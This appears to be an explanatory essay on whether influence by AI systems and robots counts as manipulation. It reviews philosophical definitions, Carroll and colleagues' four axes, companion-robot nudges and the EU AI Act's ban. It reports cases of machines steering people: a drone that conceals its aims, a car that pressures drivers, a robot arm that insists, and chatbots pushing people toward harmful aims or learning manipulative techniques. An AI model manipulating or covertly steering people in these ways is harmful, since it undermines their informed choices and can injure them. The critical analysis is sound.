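Guidance and manipulation overlap. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler introduced the term "nudge" for subtle, non-coercive influences that aim to help people choose better. Some nudges only make information easier to understand, while others rely on mental shortcuts. For example, patients seem more willing to have an operation when the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate. Philosophers have not agreed on which nudges are manipulative, according to the 2026 revision of the Stanford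 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018).

### What makes influence manipulative?

Most philosophical accounts describe manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each fits some clear examples and misses others.

On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. The clearest example would be a subliminal message that changed behaviour without conscious thought. A strict version of this account excludes guilt trips and nagging, because they affect how people deliberate. A looser version counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, including dressing smartly for a job interview, because one good suit is poor evidence of what somebody is usually like.

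Manipulation can even rely on good reasoning. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article describes a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin. James will inherit a fortune if Jacques dies, and knows that Jacques thinks life would be meaningless without God. James gives him rational arguments that God does not exist. They convince Jacques, who kills himself, as James had hoped.

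On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an inappropriate emotion. This fits Shakespeare's Iago, who makes Othello jealous without cause, but not a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, since the parent knows what the teenager is doing.

The pressure account explains nagging better. It places manipulation between persuasion and coercion, as when a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. But one person can mislead another without pressuring them, and most proponents of this account claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

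Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more examples but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Robert Noggle argued in 2025 that both work by causing a mistake, either a faulty mental state or a decision to give in against one's better judgement. But a parent who buys the phone because a quiet evening is worth the price has arguably made no mistake. Shlomo Cohen, also writing in 2025, doubts that any strict definition will work. In Cohen's view, influence is more manipulative the more closely it resembles operating a person like a mechanism.

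### Four axes for AI systems

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation by machines along four axes: incentive to change people, intent to do so, covertness and harm. The bottle robot clearly has the first two.

| Axis | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Would changing the person increase the system's reward in training? | A system can ignore an incentive, and an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance |
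| Intent | Does the system plan or reason about this effect? | Researchers disagree about how to measure it, but a definition without it would include accidents |
| Covertness | How unaware is the person of the way the system is trying to change them? | People may misunderstand the system, and asking them about its influence may prompt them to say yes |
| Harm | Would the person have been better off overall without the system's action? | The answer depends on what would have happened otherwise, and on whose values count |

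Harm is difficult to measure, even when the machine is only a robot arm. Comparing people with how they were at the start counts every change as harm, although people change anyway and often benefit. The alternative is to compare them with how they would have been without the machine's influence. In shared control, that could mean steering the arm unaided or using a robot that always complies, and the two comparisons may give different answers.

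Some researchers avoid the problem by classifying all intentional influence as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues object that this would include a tutoring program that orders maths exercises so that students learn more. The purpose of such a program is to influence students, and a student can agree to that.

They suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to affect them, and asking again afterwards whether they approve of the change. The second answer needs careful interpretation, because if a recommender has led Bob to believe conspiracy theories, he will probably approve of the change.

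### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily discover. This distinguishes it from persuasion and coercion, which are normally open. Carroll and colleagues also think that manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, an influence people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't.

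In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation can be completely open. Klenk borrows an example from Anne Barnhill, in which Janice has booked a holiday in New York that her father considers too dangerous. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing that this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels. Janice may see exactly what he is doing, but it still looks like manipulation. It isn't coercion, since she could have gone anyway.

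Another example is Zaire, who works in online marketing and had no plans to have children. As her 30th birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows how the targeting works and that the advertisers want her money, but the advertisements still make her doubt her plans.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, an attempt stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices it. The chatbot in Smith and colleagues' experiment pushed people towards a harmful aim whether or not the interface displayed warnings, and it would be odd to say that it manipulated only those who failed to notice. Requiring manipulation to be hidden could also shift responsibility to the targets, and encourage governments to educate the public instead of regulating the manipulators. Defenders of the requirement could reply that manipulation is *attempted* hidden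 influence, which would cover attempts that are discovered but not Janice's father, who is not trying to hide anything.

Klenk argues instead that manipulation is careless influence. Someone manipulates a person if they use a method to get the person to do, think or feel something, and don't care whether the method reveals any reasons the person has to do so. Even if the bottle on the right is better, the influence is careless if designers choose whichever movement most often changes people's minds, regardless of whether it shows why that bottle is better.

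This definition is very broad. It may cover a job applicant who wears a smart suit without caring whether the suit reveals a reason to hire them. Klenk accepts this breadth, treats manipulation as a morally neutral term and suspects that manipulation is often permissible, for instance when parents steer young children. Whether a particular case is wrong must then depend on something other than whether it counts as manipulation.

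### Arguments for and against guiding people

Defenders of nudging point out that some influence is unavoidable. A surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the fatality rate first, and a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article uses an analogy to argue that this doesn't justify every nudge. A man on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a job rival off the train just before the doors close. Robots also often have a more neutral option, such as moving straight ahead in the bottle task, which helps equally with either bottle.

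The machine may also know more than the person. Weak paternalism means preventing someone from harming themselves when they would have chosen differently with more information or a clearer mind. Strong paternalism overrides a voluntary choice, as motorcycle helmet laws do. Weak paternalism is easier to defend, but if the person only lacks information, the machine should obviously provide it. Steering makes more sense when there is no time to explain, for example if somebody is driving a wheelchair towards steps they haven't seen.

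In ad hoc teamwork, the partners share a goal, so the person also gains from a better plan. This is a good reason to let a machine suggest one, even if it can do so only through its actions. But people who share a goal may still disagree about how to reach it. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the participant with quadriplegia was faster with shared control but still ranked direct control first. A robot rewarded only for speed would keep giving him shared control, even though he liked it less.

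Many people object to manipulation because it undermines autonomy, the ability to make meaningful choices about one's own life. Sarah Buss replies that manipulation normally leaves the choice with the person, and that some manipulation, as in romance, is benign. Defenders of the objection can answer that false beliefs make people less able to achieve their chosen goals.

Manipulation can also support a person's autonomy. For example, someone might manipulate a friend into staying away from an abusive partner whom the friend had already decided to leave. Many people would accept this but still think an honest method would have been better. Philosophers call such an act *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is a reason against it that other reasons can outweigh. If this is correct, good results are not enough to justify a robot that steers people silently when it could get the same results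 by giving its reasons.

A related objection is that manipulation treats people as things. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator sees reasons as "causal levers". Sadigh and colleagues' car calculates the driver's response as a function of its own plan, which might seem to fit this description. That calculation alone can't be what is wrong, though, because a robot makes a similar one when it works out where to leave a plate so that somebody can reach it.

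Unequal power is a more practical concern. The designer chooses the machine's goal and can use data from many people to make its influence more effective, while each user sees only their own interactions. A user who disagrees with the goal may have no way to change it.

### Robots that nudge

In *Robotic Nudges*, Borenstein and Arkin discuss companion robots that encourage people to treat others better. Unlike paternalism, which aims to help the person it influences, these nudges mainly benefit somebody else. A robot might smile when a child shares a toy and look disappointed when the child refuses. It might tap a parent who is working, to draw their attention to a child who has been watching television alone for a long time. The tap might startle the parent, or offend them by implying criticism.

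Borenstein and Arkin expect robots to have more influence than phones or apps, because a robot has a physical presence and can use gestures and touch. They also see two differences from nudges between people. A designer can control a robot's behaviour more precisely than one person can control another's, and users may be able to choose which nudges they receive. They compare three designs:

- with opt-in, the robot nudges people only in ways they have selected;
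- with opt-out, it nudges them by default until they change the setting;
- with "no way out", they can't turn the nudges off except by not using the robot.

Opt-in respects people's choices, but some will never get round to turning on a feature that would help them. Opt-out takes advantage of this inertia, but leaving the nudges on is weak evidence of consent, since people may never have thought about them. Supporters of a no-way-out design can argue that the good of society comes first, as with speed limiters on some cars. But then the designer has to decide what is good for society, and Borenstein and Arkin note that ethical theories give conflicting answers.

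Borenstein and Arkin consider two main objections to nudging in general. One is that deliberately manipulating rational people fails to respect them, even with good motives. The other is that people can misuse the same techniques to win votes, sell things or stir up hatred. In reply, they argue that people are forgetful, distracted and sometimes reckless, so nudging is arguably justified in some circumstances. They add that a robot's influence may be easier to reverse than a biomedical treatment, because someone can switch the robot off. That is less reassuring if the person depends on the robot for other help. They leave open whether robots should try to make people more ethical.

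### Comparing four machines

The experiments on influence include machines that guide people in very different ways.

| Machine | Whose goal does it serve? | Does the person know? | Can they refuse at low cost? | How sure is it that its choice is better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm that insists, then yields | The task score, with a penalty for disagreement | They see the movement but not the reason for it | Usually, by continuing to push | Certain in the experiment, but it would have to estimate this in a real kitchen |
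| Teammate that tries a better convention | The team's | They see its actions but may not recognise a test | Usually, although the team may lose points meanwhile | Fairly sure which convention scores more, but unsure whether the partner can follow it |
| Drone that conceals its aims | Its own | No, because it gains from their uncertainty | Not safely, if it gives way only at the last moment | It makes no estimate of what is better for the person |
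| Car that slows drivers | Its own | They see the manoeuvre but may not know its purpose | Often only by risking a collision | It predicts how the driver will respond, not whether the driver will benefit |

The teammate is the easiest to defend, because both partners gain if its plan works and it gives up if its partner doesn't follow. It might still count as manipulation under Klenk's definition, because training rewards it for a higher score whether or not its actions show the partner why the new convention is better. Even so, few people would mind. They would have more reason to object if the teammate kept testing a partner who couldn't change, or one who wanted something from the task besides points.

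The accounts disagree more about the arm. Its influence was not hidden in any obvious sense, because people could see it move and the researchers had told them that it might not follow their inputs. It also doesn't rely on false beliefs. But it does apply mild pressure, and it is manipulative on Klenk's definition because its reward doesn't depend on whether people learn why one bottle is better.

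Showing the person a true reason would help on any of these accounts. The arm should also yield early, before it gets so close to its preferred bottle that the person's refusal makes no difference.

The drone is a clear case of hidden influence, but it fits the trickery account less well. If it chooses at random whether to give way early, a person who thinks the chances are even is correct about the odds, but the drone has kept them from knowing what it will do next. Bluffing is acceptable in poker because the players have agreed to a game that includes it, whereas a person walking across a room has made no such agreement.

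In the lane-changing example, how much choice the driver has depends on how the car moves in. If the car edges in, the driver gets a reward of 3 for continuing and 6 for braking, which puts pressure on the driver but still leaves a choice. If the car cuts in sharply, the rewards are −50 for continuing and 2 for braking, so braking is the only acceptable option. That comes close to coercion as the philosopher Allen Wood defines it, which is limiting someone's acceptable choices to one.

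The driver doesn't have to believe anything false in either case. The car changes the situation instead of the driver's beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether to call that manipulation. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. On this view, whether the car takes somebody's right of way or endangers them matters more than whether its behaviour meets a definition of manipulation. The car's purpose also matters, because slowing a driver to prevent a crash is much easier to justify than doing so to get ahead.

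### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems, but only if all four of these conditions hold:

- someone puts the system on the market or into service, or uses it;
- the system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques";
- these techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by making them considerably less able to reach an informed decision, and they decide something they otherwise would not have;
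- this causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament's amendments extended coverage to manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, and systems that distort behaviour without aiming to. The Parliament's June 2023 text, quoted in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), required only that harm be "likely", while the final text requires that it be "reasonably likely".

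In its current official interpretation, the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025), the European Commission writes that the ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. For example, a chatbot might learn manipulative techniques from its training data or because they earn high ratings from people. Incidental manipulation does not count as purposeful if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

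The Act doesn't require manipulation to be hidden. Recital 29, an explanatory passage in its preamble, covers techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. Under the same recital, the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as physical rehabilitation with the patient's consent. Ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not harmful manipulation in itself.

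The harm threshold narrows the ban considerably. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises or temporary discomfort would not normally be enough. In one of the Commission's examples, a wellbeing chatbot gets people to exercise without rest or water, which could cause a heart attack. The ban would apply even if the provider did not intend this harm. Companies that violate the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

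The arm and the teammate would almost certainly be legal, since neither causes significant harm. A car that only delays people would probably be legal too, and a driver who brakes for a car in front is making an informed decision. A commercial drone that concealed its aims and was reasonably likely to injure someone would come much closer to being banned. A laboratory study with such a drone would normally fall outside the Act, which exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for science. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

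Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, calls the AI Act's notion of significant harm ambiguous. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that a chatbot could worsen somebody's mental health over months or years through conversations that each seem insignificant. The Act covers harm that builds up over time, but Krook doubts that it will prevent this. Labelling the chatbot as an AI may not help either, because people can become attached to it anyway, and some evidence suggests that such labels increase their trust.

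The courts may eventually settle some of these questions. The European Commission describes its guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that authorities have to assess each case individually. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable six months later. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action.

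### What developers publish

AI companies also set rules for their own systems. In 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In that version's chain of command, OpenAI's own rules came first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Models were also supposed to consider the intent behind an instruction.

If the designers of a robot arm adopted similar rules, their safety limits would come first, and within those limits the joystick command would normally decide which bottle the arm picks up. The robot could still question a command in light of the person's intent, for instance if the person can't see that a bottle is about to slip. But the rules don't determine how long the arm may insist, so the designers would still have to choose a penalty for disagreement.
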